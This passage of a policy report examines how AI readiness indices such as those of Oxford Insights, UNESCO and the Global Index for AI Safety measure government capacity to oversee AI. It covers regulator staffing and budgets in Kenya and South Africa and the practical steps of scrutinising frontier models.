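A future study of oversight would also have trouble separating the effect of the score from that of the controls, because the 2023 Oxford Insights index includes government effectiveness, which is one of them. If income and effectiveness together accounted for 80% of the variation in the score, the margin of error on b would be more than twice as large as if they were unrelated to it. With fewer than 200 countries to study, researchers might not be able to tell a useful score from a useless one. Using the 2025 Governance pillar instead of the total could help, because it varies widely among countries with similar incomes.

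### The January 2026 correction

A score also has to be reliable before it can predict anything. In a footnote to the corrected 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues state that the December version "included incorrect scores and rankings", but they do not explain what went wrong.

Newspapers, banks and governments had already used the December figures. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *+14 spots in a year* (2025) that the country ranked 40th, and the correction moved it to 41st. The table below compares the December figures, from Cruz and the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais, with the January ranks. The January scores are calculated from the six pillar scores and the weights inferred earlier.

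| Country | December score | January score | December rank | January rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 77.27 | 80.81 | 3 | 2 |
| China | 75.55 | 76.27 | 6 | 8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 66.87 | 69.86 | 23 | 19 |
| Philippines | 57.76 | 60.51 | 49 | 43 |
| Egypt | 57.53 | 59.10 | 51 | 52 |
| Lebanon | 34.38 | 34.26 | 113 | 117 |

China and Egypt fell in the ranking even though their scores rose, because other countries gained more. Lebanon lost four places over about a tenth of a point. Most of the broad order stayed the same. Among the 17 East Asian governments whose December ranks Cruz reported, the average change was about three places, and Singapore, Japan, Cambodia and Myanmar did not move. But some neighbours switched order. Indonesia was 15 places ahead of Vietnam in December and one place behind it in January.

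Small differences in rank mean little even in the corrected version. Greece, the Philippines and Iceland rank 42nd, 43rd and 44th, but their scores are all within about 0.02 points of each other. The correction changed the Philippines' score by 2.75 points.

Oxford Insights seems to have corrected the data and not the weights, because the same weights reproduce the December totals for both the Philippines and Lebanon. The AI Infrastructure pillar score rose by exactly 1.39 points in both countries, which suggests an error that affected many countries in the same way.

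The Philippines' Governance score also rose, from 70.84 to 83.34, which accounts for about two-thirds of the country's total gain. Lebanon's Governance score stayed the same. A change of exactly 12.50 points looks more like a researcher regrading one item than a revision to a statistic. It is slightly larger than the gap between Singapore's and Ghana's Governance scores.

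## What the assessments show about technical staff in regulators

The main readiness assessments include many questions about national AI talent and several about civil service training, but none appears to count the AI specialists in the regulators that would have to examine an AI system. A country might have thousands of data scientists and an AI course in every ministry, while its data protection authority employs nobody who can test a bank's credit model.

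### What the instruments ask about people

The published definitions of the Oxford Insights pillars mention a country's supply of skilled people but not its regulators' staff. UNESCO's questionnaire covers the teams responsible for AI governance only through an open-ended question.

The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) seems a more likely source of information on regulators' staff, because it measures how governments themselves use digital technology. It covers 197 economies with 48 indicators and sorts the economies into four groups, from A (extensive) to D (low), instead of ranking them. Two of the indicators come close to the subject, one on whether a country has a data protection authority and the other on whether its government has a strategy or programme to improve digital skills in the public sector.

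The first of these answers does not depend on the authority's size. In 2021, The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that Kenya's new data protection office had 10 employees, although the government had approved 92 posts. Kenya could have answered "yes" with either number. The skills indicator, which UNESCO borrowed for its questionnaire, has a similar weakness. Fewer than half of the economies have the kind of programme it covers, even after a quarter of them improved their answer between 2022 and 2025.

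Kenya, Bangladesh and Chile are in group A, South Africa is in group B and Namibia is in group C. Donors can't infer the relative technical strength of these countries' regulators from the groups, because most of the indicators concern things like tax portals, payroll systems and digital signatures. The data are also mostly self-reported. Officials in 158 economies completed the survey, and the Bank's team searched public sources for the other 39, including Namibia.

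The OECD (2026) comes closer to covering regulators in the questionnaire for its AI Policy Toolkit, a self-assessment it is developing with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments. One of the 85 questions is whether a country has funded programmes to train public servants on AI "for building technical and regulatory capacity". The OECD separates this from training public servants to use AI in their own work, a useful distinction that the World Bank and UNESCO do not make. It also asks whether ministries, regulators and other key institutions have clearly defined roles for decisions about AI, such as a chief AI officer or a dedicated team.

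A government answers each question by ticking one of four boxes: "No / Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes / Implemented". It could tick "Yes / Implemented" for a course that trained officials, even if none of them worked for a regulator. Because "no" and "don't know" share a box, the answers also do not distinguish a country without a programme from one whose officials don't know whether it has one.

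| Assessment | National talent | Civil service training | Staff inside regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | Supply of skilled people | No separate measure described | No separate measure described |
| UNESCO's RAM | AI researchers, data scientists and Kaggle grandmasters | Whether a digital skills programme exists | Open question about AI governance teams |
| World Bank, 2025 | United Nations Human Capital Index | Whether a digital skills strategy or programme exists | Whether a data protection authority exists |
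| OECD toolkit, 2026 | University programmes, retention and recruitment from abroad | Whether funded programmes exist, including for regulatory capacity | Whether institutions have defined roles for AI decisions |

Rich countries don't seem to count these specialists either. The OECD found that 32 of 36 countries reported training programmes to support AI in government, but that figure does not measure how many people in each country can examine an AI system. The lack of a headcount is therefore not simply a result of poor statistics in developing countries.

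### What UNESCO's country assessments found

UNESCO's assessments include several statements about skills in government, mostly without numbers. The assessments also contain many numbers, but most of these describe the whole population.

| Country | Finding about people | Date | Who it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Substantial knowledge gaps about governing technology | 2023 | Public sector |
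| Namibia | Gaps in AI expertise | 2025 | Policymakers |
| Bangladesh | Need for capacity building | 2025 | Policymakers |
| Cambodia | Critical demand for advanced AI talent | 2025 | Whole country |
| South Africa | 15% have basic digital skills and 5% have advanced ones | Summarised in November 2025 | Whole population |
| Indonesia | 9 million more technology workers needed by 2030 | Summarised in November 2025 | Whole economy |

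The finding about Chile comes from experts who took part in the 2023 consultation. UNESCO was still citing it more than two years later, in November 2025, as an example of what its assessments had revealed. Chile's regulators may have hired or lost technical staff since then. Because the assessment gives no starting number, it can't be used to tell whether the gap has narrowed.

Namibia's assessment recommends closing gaps in AI expertise among policymakers and creating a national institute for responsible AI, according to van der Walt in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*. Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026), who work at the national research commission responsible for the country's AI strategy, also list local expertise among the gaps the strategy has to address, alongside regulation, data, infrastructure, financing and cybersecurity. Their account makes the finding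 more credible because it comes from inside the government, but no more precise.

Anyone counting Namibia's specialists would first have to decide which government bodies to include. CIPIT's *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains that the communications ministry, the communications regulator, the research commission and the Office of the Prime Minister all have some responsibility for digital policy. The assessment found unclear mandates and overlapping duties among government bodies. If each of these four offices had one engineer, the count would be four, but those engineers might not be able to work together on a case.

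The finding about Bangladesh led to training for officials. In June 2026, UNESCO and the government held a three-day course in Dhaka for senior officials, procurement staff and the people responsible for technology in various ministries, according to Bangla Outlook's *Bangladesh strengthens civil service capacity for ethical AI governance* (2026). Including procurement staff makes sense because they can refuse to buy a system whose maker will not provide test results. But three days is only long enough to teach officials which questions to ask a vendor, not how to check the answers.

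The published summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* describes new master's degrees in AI and data science and a critical demand for advanced talent, but it gives no staff figures. New graduates could eventually help a Cambodian regulator if it has vacancies and can compete with other employers.

South Africa's figures are more specific, but national percentages are of limited use here. UNESCO compares the country's 15% and 5% with global averages of roughly 44% and 7.5%, so South Africa is clearly behind. Yet 5% of its population is about three million people, and a regulator might need thirty of them. Whether it can hire them depends far more on its budget, its salaries and the work it offers than on whether the national figure is 5% or 7.5%.

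For Kenya, the same UNESCO summary highlights that internet access reaches 17% of people in rural areas and 44% in cities, and that the country's nine data centres are concentrated in Nairobi. For Senegal, it notes that women make up fewer than 30% of students in science and technology. These findings are important for understanding who will benefit from AI, but they do not help establish whether either country's data protection authority could examine a model.

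### A survey of public servants

Apolitical, a company that runs an online learning network for governments, surveys public servants directly through its AI Readiness Check, a free online questionnaire. Apolitical (2026) reports that 5,000 public servants from 26 countries completed it in 2025, and 76% of them said they used generative AI tools. Among "AI implementers", the public servants who design and deliver AI systems, only 26% said they were familiar with frameworks for ethical AI (Apolitical, 2026). Among leaders who responded, 70% said their organisations were running AI pilots or planned to within a year, while 41% said they had a plan for buying AI systems.

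The respondents chose to take part, so they do not represent all public servants. People who already use AI are probably more likely to complete an online check about it, which would make 76% too high. Only a quarter of the implementers who took the check know ethical frameworks, and the share among all implementers could well be lower, since those who took it were interested enough to do so. People may also have taken the check because they felt unprepared, in which case the true share would be higher.

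Apolitical also has an interest in the subject, because it offers training through the Government AI Campus, which runs the check with support from Google's philanthropic arm. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that governments need more training, though it does not make the answers wrong.

The survey's questions limit what it can show about oversight more than its sample does. Implementers build and introduce AI systems, so a regulator would examine their work. Knowing about an ethical framework is also different from being able to test a system against it. An average of fewer than 200 respondents per country would also include very few of the specialists in a small regulator.

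### Headcounts and budgets at two regulators

Most of the direct evidence about staff is in documents that index makers do not use. Data protection authorities are a good place to start because many developing countries have one and AI systems often process personal data. The authorities in South Africa and Kenya publish a fair amount about themselves.

South Africa's Information Regulator enforces the country's laws on data protection and access to information. Its chairperson recalls that it began in late 2016 with five members, copies of the data protection law and the use of a boardroom. By 2025 it had 112 staff, according to its *2025/2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025). It received 1,727 reports of security breaches in the 2024–25 financial year and expected close to 2,500 the following year.

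To handle the breaches, the regulator planned to bring together skilled staff from its data protection and information technology divisions. In March 2026 it advertised for a manager in this area (Information Regulator, *Senior Manager Security Compromise and Technology Safeguards*, 2026). Someone who can trace how hackers broke into a database has useful skills for examining AI, but may not know how to test whether a credit model treats some applicants unfairly. The total of 112 also includes lawyers, administrators and staff who handle requests for government records, so the number who could test a model must be much smaller.

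The regulator's budget is growing slowly. Vulekamali's *Information Regulator*, a page on South Africa's public budget website, lists R271.5 million (about US$15 million) for 2025–26 and R280.6 million for 2026–27, an increase of 3.4%. Breach reports were expected to rise by about 45% between 2024–25 and 2025–26. Even with slow budget growth, the regulator's chief executive planned to hire more people, according to *InfoReg accelerates digital projects despite budget constraints* (Malinga, 2025).

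In April 2026, two of the regulator's five member seats were empty, one full-time and one part-time, and a parliamentary committee shortlisted ten candidates for interview, according to the South African Government's *Parliament shortlists candidates for vacancies at Information Regulator*. The members lead the organisation and are not technical staff. Still, it is easier for an outsider to learn of these vacancies than to learn whether the regulator employs any machine learning engineers.

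By 2021, Kenya's Public Service Commission had approved 92 posts for the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, 57 for "technical officers" and 35 for support staff. "Technical" here seems to mean everyone who does the office's main work, which would include lawyers and people who investigate complaints. An index maker could easily mistake all 57 posts for engineering jobs.

Kenya's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* includes the data protection office's own account of the year to June 2025. The office had KSh 860.3 million (about US$6.7 million), spent almost all of it and hired twelve people. It carried out 46 audits and inspections, reviewed 76 assessments of how organisations' use of personal data might harm people, and received 2,071 complaints. By January 2026, it had received 9,061 complaints in total and issued 184 compensation orders,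 according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

The regulator is busy and has real powers, and some of its leaders have technical backgrounds. The deputy commissioner for complaints and investigations has a degree in computer science. The deputy commissioner for compliance has a master's in business information technology and a degree in mathematics. Both are certified information systems auditors. No readiness index records these qualifications, although they are better evidence of technical judgement than the existence of a digital skills programme.

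The office's training figures give reason for caution about such programmes. It trained 73 staff on information technology in the year, almost three times its target of 25, at a three-day event about Office 365 and the office's technology policies. That training is reasonable for an office to give, but it would not help anyone examine an AI system. The figure of 73 is also an unreliable headcount, since it might include interns or leave out people who did not attend.

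The table below sets out the verified figures for the two regulators. A dash means that there is no verified figure.

| | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 10 (2021) | 112 (2025) |
| Approved posts | 92 (2021) | – |
| Annual budget | KSh 860.3 million (2024–25) | R271.5 million (2025–26) |
| New staff hired | 12 (2024–25) | – |
| Known vacancies | – | 2 of 5 members (April 2026) |
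| Main caseload | 2,071 complaints (2024–25) | 1,727 breach reports (2024–25) |
| Staff able to test an AI system | – | – |
| Pay gap with private employers | – | – |
| Specialists who left | – | – |

The last three rows, which matter most for oversight, are empty for both countries. Kenya and South Africa are among the better documented cases, so they probably give too favourable a picture of developing countries. Information about dedicated AI bodies is even harder to find. Rwanda, for instance, has set up a Responsible AI Office, but there is no verified figure for its technical staff.

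Even a headcount could understate the capacity of a regulator that uses outside experts. Kenya's data protection office relies partly on outside auditors it has accredited, so it can have an organisation audited without employing all the necessary experts. But this capacity depends on what the audited organisations can pay. The office missed its audit target because some private organisations could not afford the auditors' fees.

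### Pay and departures

Most accounts of technical staff in developing countries are based on the assumption that regulators lose people to private companies and to employers abroad, but the published evidence for this is almost entirely general statements. The assumption is very plausible, since companies in many countries want the same skills and can often pay more.

In its plan, South Africa's Information Regulator lists as a risk that it cannot match industry standards on technology staff and systems, and adds that budget cuts may leave it unable to afford the skills it needs. A regulator's plan is a good source on this because its managers know which candidates turned them down. But managers who want a larger budget also have a reason to stress the problem. The plan does not compare the regulator's salaries with those of a bank or a telecoms company.

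The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* is the broadest source on staff departures. It draws on a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with senior officials from 12 African countries. It reports that most countries have institutions with relevant mandates, such as data protection authorities and telecoms regulators, but that their technical capacity to assess AI risks is limited. Skills shortages affect regulators as well as technical work, and emigration makes them worse. The case study gives no figures for how many people left, which institutions they worked for or where they went.

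Other reports agree, but they add less evidence than they seem to. Shehu and Onunwa found that 35 African countries have data protection laws but that few have regulators with the technical capacity to audit algorithms. CIPIT's *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report*, a review of public documents from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, also mentions limited technical capacity among regulators. But it takes that statement from the OECD's case study, so the CIPIT and OECD reports both rely on the same workshop and are not separate evidence for the point.

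Regulators in developing countries probably are short of AI specialists. Officials, regulators and outside researchers all describe the shortage, and nobody seems to have found a developing country whose regulators have plenty. But these statements don't establish how large the problem is, so a donor cannot tell from them whether a 20% pay supplement would keep most of a regulator's engineers or whether banks are offering them three times their salary.

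Money is a problem beyond salaries. Kenya's data protection office launched a KSh 12.6 billion plan for 2025 to 2029 (Njaaga, 2025, *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*). Spread evenly over five years, that is about KSh 2.5 billion a year, almost three times what the office received in 2024–25. Unless its funding rises sharply, the office will have to drop or delay some of the plan, and technical posts are easy to delay because nobody loses a job.

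Kenya's first data protection commissioner is due to leave in late 2026 at the end of a single six-year term. allAfrica reported in August that applicants to succeed her needed a degree in data science, law, information technology or a related field. The next commissioner could therefore be an engineer or a lawyer, and the choice may influence which specialists the office hires.

### How national talent can grow while a regulator shrinks

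Because regulators employ so few specialists, changes in their staff barely affect national figures. Suppose a country has 2,000 AI specialists, ten of whom work for its regulators. Over two years, its universities produce another 400. Banks and technology companies expand, and six of the regulators' specialists resign, four to join local companies and two to move abroad.

The country now has 2,398 specialists, an increase of 20%. If an index scores countries from 0 to 100 relative to a leading country with 10,000 specialists, this country's talent score rises from 20 to 24, but its regulators have lost 60% of their technical staff. Even if all ten of the regulators' specialists had emigrated, the national total would have fallen by only 0.5% before counting new graduates.

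The two changes may also have the same cause. A growing AI industry attracts students and foreign experts, which raises the talent score, but it also offers a regulator's engineers better jobs. An engineer who leaves a central bank to build credit models for a lender still counts towards national talent and might also raise the country's scores for industry and AI use, even though the central bank has lost someone who could check those models.

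Measures to keep talent in the country do not necessarily help regulators keep their technical staff. The OECD asks in its toolkit whether governments have measures to retain AI researchers and highly skilled professionals, such as better career paths, competitive stipends and support for entrepreneurs. A grant that persuaded a regulator's best engineer to start a company at home instead of moving abroad would be a success by this standard but would still leave the regulator with a vacancy.

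Training can have a similar effect, because officials who learn to examine AI also become more attractive to other employers. The number of officials trained is therefore a poor substitute for the number still in their jobs a year later. In May 2026, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, both United Nations agencies, held a four-day course in Nairobi for 30 policymakers, regulators and other officials from 20 countries, according to the Joint SDG Fund. With an average of 1.5 participants per country, a government may lose everything it gained from the course if one person changes jobs.

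National talent is still relevant to oversight. A regulator in a country with almost no AI specialists will struggle to hire any, whatever it pays, and a larger pool makes it easier to replace people who leave. Talent scores are therefore more useful for judging whether a regulator could build a technical team in the long run than whether it has one now.

### Whether staffing data are too scarce to score

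Index makers can reasonably defend leaving out regulators' staff, because they need data for most of the countries they cover and no international organisation publishes the number of AI specialists in each country's regulators. If Oxford Insights added such an indicator today, it would have to estimate most of the values or leave them blank.

This is a good argument against ranking 195 countries by their regulators' staff this year, but a weaker one against collecting the data, because most of the data already exist. Every regulator knows who is on its payroll. Kenya's data protection office prepared a payroll report each month in 2024–25 and had the Public Service Commission approve its new staffing plan. South Africa's Information Regulator included its headcount in its annual plan, and the country's budget website breaks down the regulator's spending into items such as travel and training.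 Job advertisements show which technical posts a regulator is trying to fill.

Organisations that assess readiness also have the contacts they need. More than 1,000 officials answered the World Bank's latest survey. UNESCO's assessors already work closely with governments, and UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 further national assessments, with ten more under way. Any of these organisations could ask a country's data protection authority, central bank and telecoms regulator how many of their employees have tested an AI system or reviewed technical evidence about one. A manager at a regulator the size of South Africa's could probably answer in an afternoon.

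Some governments would not reply, and others would give poor answers. The World Bank tried to collect data on how much people use government systems, but only a few economies could provide strong evidence. It also found that personnel and payroll systems had deteriorated in some countries, mostly those affected by conflict or fragility. Regulators in these countries are likely to have few specialists, so the gaps in the data would not be random.

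Searching public documents can fill some gaps, though it tends to penalise governments that publish little. Eleven economies dropped a group in the World Bank's index between 2022 and 2025, and five of them had not taken part in the survey. The Bank acknowledges that they may have fallen because its team could not find public evidence of what they had. Assessors should therefore record "no answer" separately from "no staff". The OECD's format does not allow this because "no" and "don't know" share a box.

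In its 2024–25 report, Kenya's data protection office gives two figures for the enforcement notices it issued (53 and 16) and two for penalty notices (7 and 20). The figures may count different things. Official staff counts can be unclear in the same way, so an assessor should ask what a regulator's "technical officers" do before accepting the number reported.

Information about pay and departures is more sensitive than headcounts. In a team of three, publishing that one person resigned for a higher salary nearly identifies that person. Regulators could instead report the salary range for a technical post and how many such posts have been vacant for more than six months. Regulators already disclose information about individual posts when they want to fill them, as in South Africa's advertisement for a senior technical manager.

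## Whether the assessments capture scrutiny of frontier models

An assessment could be a fair guide to a government's capacity to regulate ordinary AI and still not show whether it can scrutinise frontier models. A data protection authority with one good auditor may be able to examine a local bank's credit model, because the bank has an office in the country and a legal duty to answer questions. A frontier model is harder to examine because people use it for thousands of different purposes, its developer is usually abroad, and a new version may come out within months.

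### What scrutiny involves

Suppose the makers of a popular messaging app add a new frontier model to it, and a communications regulator worries that fraudsters will use the model to write scam messages in local languages. The regulator would have five tasks.

A government that wants to scrutinize a frontier model first needs access to it. An ordinary paid account is enough to test the public version with its safeguards in place. To learn what the model could do if somebody got around those safeguards, testers need a version without them. Only the developer can supply that version, unless it has published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. Testing a model before release, or reading the developer's internal records, requires either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

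The regulator then has to design and run an evaluation. Its testers write requests like those a fraudster might make, decide in advance which answers count as harmful, run the requests and grade the replies. Rare failures make this expensive. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, then with 95% confidence

failure rate < 3/n (approximately).

The testers need about 300 replies in a row without a failure to conclude that the model fails less than 1% of the time. Testing ten types of scam in each of five languages therefore takes 15,000 replies. At a minute each, grading them would take one person 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Software can do much of the grading, but a speaker of each language has to check it, and the team has to repeat the work when the developer changes the model. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of request that the testers thought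 of, so good evaluators also spend time trying to break the safeguards in new ways.

A third task is to judge the developer's own safety documents. At least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks describe the tests and precautions that developers intend to adopt as their models become more capable. A regulator has to check whether the developer ran the tests, whether they were hard enough and whether the results support its conclusions. In this example, the regulator would also check whether anyone had tested the model in its country's languages. One experienced person can do much of this without special access or computing power, so it is probably the cheapest of the five tasks for a small government.

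If a wave of scams follows, the regulator has to find out whether the model wrote the messages, who requested them and why the safeguards failed. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that watermarks and other ways of identifying AI content can help researchers trace a model's outputs when developers apply them consistently. But a watermark won't identify the person who made the request, so the regulator needs the company's records for that.

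Finally, it has to compel a change. It might order the developer to repair the safeguards or the app's owner to switch the model off. The second order may be easier to enforce if the app's owner has a local office. California, where several leading developers are based, has more direct power. Iida and colleagues describe its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, which requires developers to monitor risks and be transparent about them, with fines of up to US$1 million.

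### A well-resourced institute

The UK AI Security Institute is one of the best-resourced bodies that do this work. According to the OECD, it evaluates models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers before and after release. It also builds benchmarks and testing tools, publishes its methods and contributes to international standards. In 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and widened its remit to include AI-enabled cyberattacks.

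In 2023, the UK government committed an initial £100 million (about US$125 million) to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. These figures are not current, and the £100 million was not an annual budget, but they indicate the institute's scale. For comparison, Kenya's entire data protection office received about US$6.7 million in 2024–25.

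Even with these resources, the institute doesn't carry out all five tasks. The government set it up as an evaluator, not a regulator, so only other parts of the state can compel a change. A poorer country could focus on local languages and uses or share the work with others instead of copying the institute in full. But a government with two or three specialists could not test every major model as the institute does.

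### Matching the tasks to the indicators

Neither Oxford Insights nor UNESCO set out to assess frontier oversight specifically. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) is closer in subject, since it scores 40 countries on their readiness to deal with AI safety problems. It uses the same framework as the *AGILE Index 2025*, which covers AI governance in general.

The safety index's six pillars cover the risks a country faces, its institutions, its laws and policies, its research, its international participation and its planning for existential risk. The United States scores highest (76.0), followed by the United Kingdom (74.6) and China (72.7). Peru scores lowest (15.8). The index includes only one African country, South Africa, and no low-income countries.

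The table below matches the five tasks to the nearest indicator in each instrument. "Measured" would mean that assessors recorded whether a government could do the task or had done it. A "stand-in" is something related that might accompany the ability to do the task. The Oxford Insights column relies on the 2025 pillar definitions and regional chapters, which do not name all 69 indicators.

| Task | Oxford Insights, 2025 | UNESCO's RAM | *Global Index for AI Safety* |
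|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining access | Absent | Stand-in: whether regulators or courts can request information about AI systems | Absent |
| Designing and running evaluations | Stand-in: an AI safety institute or membership of the international network | Stand-in: open question about AI governance teams | Stand-in: whether a national AI safety institution exists |
| Judging a developer's safety report | Stand-in: a risk assessment method in the national strategy | Absent | Stand-in: AI safety publications |
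| Investigating an incident | Stand-in: a commitment to monitor AI risks | Stand-in: a law or policy on monitoring and redress for harms | Stand-in: number of reported incidents |
| Compelling a change | Stand-in: the regulatory part of the Governance pillar | Stand-in: whether binding AI regulation exists | Stand-in: laws and regulations on AI safety |

None of the fifteen entries is "measured"; twelve are stand-ins and three are absent. Some of the stand-ins, such as a risk assessment method in a national strategy, count as matches only on a generous reading.

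The institutions pillar of the *Global Index for AI Safety* looks closest to measuring scrutiny of frontier models, because its stated purpose is to show whether a country has an institutional basis for assessing AI safety risks. Researchers scored it from public information. The published method does not mention an institution's staff, budget, the models it can access or the tests it has run.

This approach leads to some odd comparisons, such as between the UK institute and Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which both appear in the index's list of institutions in nine countries. Argentina's security ministry created the unit to use AI against crime, and the index's source is a government page about new tools for fighting cybercrime. Using AI to find criminals is a different job from testing whether a frontier model is safe, even if the police unit has capable engineers.

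The incident indicator could even penalize good oversight. It uses the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, in which the yearly total rose from 366 in 2022 to 7,979 in 2024. A country with more incidents receives a lower score, on the assumption that it faces greater problems. That is reasonable for measuring exposure to risk, but a regulator that investigated incidents and published its findings might add to its country's total, while a government that never looked would have fewer recorded incidents.

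Research is a more useful sign, since a country with many AI safety researchers has people who could read a developer's report critically. China and the United States produced 57% of the safety papers from the 40 countries. However, the index counts papers on privacy and data security as well as papers on how advanced models behave. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in the top three for the share of their AI papers that concern safety, but neither has an institution on the index's list.

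Scores on the existential risk pillar depend largely on where AI companies are based. Government planning carries 60% of the weight, and every country currently scores zero on it. The other 40% comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave to six AI companies in 2024, the highest of which was Anthropic's D+. All six companies are in the United States, the United Kingdom or China, so the other 37 countries have no graded company to earn them points. Brazil would gain no points on this pillar even if it examined foreign models thoroughly.

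### Kenya's Resilience score

In the 2025 Oxford Insights index, Kenya scores 70.74 for Resilience, the pillar that includes monitoring new risks to safety and security. That score ranks 18th in the world, above Canada's (67.57) and the Netherlands' (66.61). The next-highest score in sub-Saharan Africa is Côte d'Ivoire's 57.53.

Iida and colleagues do not explain which indicators produce Kenya's score. Membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024, probably counts, as it seems to for Australia and New Zealand. Kenya is the only member in its region. The East Asia chapter also mentions membership or a national institute in discussing the pillar.

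The Resilience scores fit the idea that network membership counts towards them. The *Global Index for AI Safety* records that eight of its 40 countries attended the network's first meeting. Those eight and Kenya all rank in the top 23 for Resilience, with an average score of 79, compared with a world average of about 48. Most of the nine are rich, though, and would probably score well without membership.

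A fairer comparison is with countries that have scores similar to Kenya's in Policy Capacity and Governance, the other two pillars closest to oversight. Seven countries score within five points of Kenya in both.

| Country | Policy Capacity | Governance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 69.00 | 70.63 | 70.74 |
| Bulgaria | 65.00 | 71.25 | 62.86 |
| Costa Rica | 69.00 | 66.00 | 58.76 |
| Jordan | 69.50 | 69.64 | 57.39 |
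| Peru | 72.50 | 72.50 | 55.57 |
| Russia | 65.50 | 74.14 | 47.13 |
| United Arab Emirates | 73.00 | 72.50 | 43.15 |
| Mauritius | 65.50 | 72.50 | 36.76 |

The seven average 51.66 for Resilience, 19 points below Kenya. None of them was a founding member of the network in its own right, although Bulgaria is linked to it through the European Union. Membership could explain part of the gap, but seven countries are too few to estimate how much.

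It cannot explain why Kenya is ahead of Canada, which is also a member and has its own institute. A country can also score well without an institute. Denmark has the highest Resilience score in the world, 90.01, and the *Global Index for AI Safety* lists no Danish institution. The rest of Kenya's score must come from other indicators, which might concern risk monitoring, or the jobs and environmental issues that the pillar also covers. Kenya may be one of the 13 sub-Saharan countries whose strategies commit to monitoring AI risks, or one of the four that set out a detailed method, but Iida and colleagues do not name these countries.

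Under the weights inferred earlier, Resilience makes up a tenth of the total. If Kenya had scored 51.66 on Resilience, its total would have fallen from 52.55 to 50.64, and its rank from 68th to 70th. A donor who looked only at the overall ranking would hardly notice the difference, but one who followed the sensible advice to look at Resilience separately could conclude that Kenya was better prepared than the Netherlands to deal with frontier models.

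It is unclear whether Kenya has an AI safety institute separate from its ministries, and there are no verified figures for the staff or budget of one. Kenya took part in a joint test by network members in 2025 that covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, so some of its officials or researchers have experience of evaluation. It is unknown whether the country has tested a frontier model by itself.

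Kenya's diplomacy is easier to follow. In September 2026, its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, said Kenya was working with others on an AI safety declaration (Capital FM, *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*, 2026). Australia and the United Kingdom are involved, and Kenya's efforts focus particularly on protecting children. Later that month, Kenya signed two papers on AI cooperation in New York. Diarra (2026), in *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet*, reported that neither they nor the country's strategy bill had funding. Shehu and Onunwa had listed 152 billion shillings for Kenya's AI plans up to 2030, so at least some of that sum may have been a target more than a budget.

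Some assessments count declarations, which a country can sign without hiring anyone. The *Global Index for AI Safety* bases its international participation pillar on ten statements, meetings and dialogues. If Kenya were added to the index and the list were updated, the country might gain points for signing a new declaration before it had employed any evaluators.

### Access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). These organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. A central bank without access could not check what the model might do to its country's payment systems, however good its engineers were.

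In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Any regulator with an account could then test the public version, but still could not see directly what the model would do without the safeguards, which is what a bank's security team would most want to know.

The US government has much stronger means of getting access. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let it examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes both events. The department could force the withdrawal because Anthropic is an American company.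 Few other governments could make a leading developer withdraw a model worldwide.

The European Union has gained comparable powers through the size of its market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A smaller country could pass the same law, but a developer might leave that country rather than hand over an unreleased model.

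It is unclear whether any low- or middle-income country's government had access to an American frontier model before its release in 2026. China is a special case because some leading developers are based there.

Kenya has at least established formal contact with a frontier developer. It signed an agreement with Anthropic on September 22 during the United Nations General Assembly, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills* lists the agreement's subjects as skills, research, safety and public-sector applications. Cooperation on safety could mean that Kenyan officials test models before release, or only that they attend a workshop.

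Whitehead (2026) points out in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that the signing came days after Anthropic named Kenya in a threat report. Companies use such reports to describe how people have misused their models. The reports are valuable to a government that would otherwise not know about the misuse, but the company decides what to include. If Kenyan investigators wanted to check the account or identify the people responsible, they would need records that Anthropic holds. An agreement that gave them a named contact and a deadline for replies would help them investigate incidents, even if they never ran an evaluation.

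Kenya may have some bargaining power. *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (Munga, 2026) argues that the United States needs strategic relationships with emerging African markets to carry out its global AI plans, and should start with Kenya. If Washington agrees, Kenya could ask for access to model evaluations as part of a deal. Poorer and smaller countries have less to offer in return.

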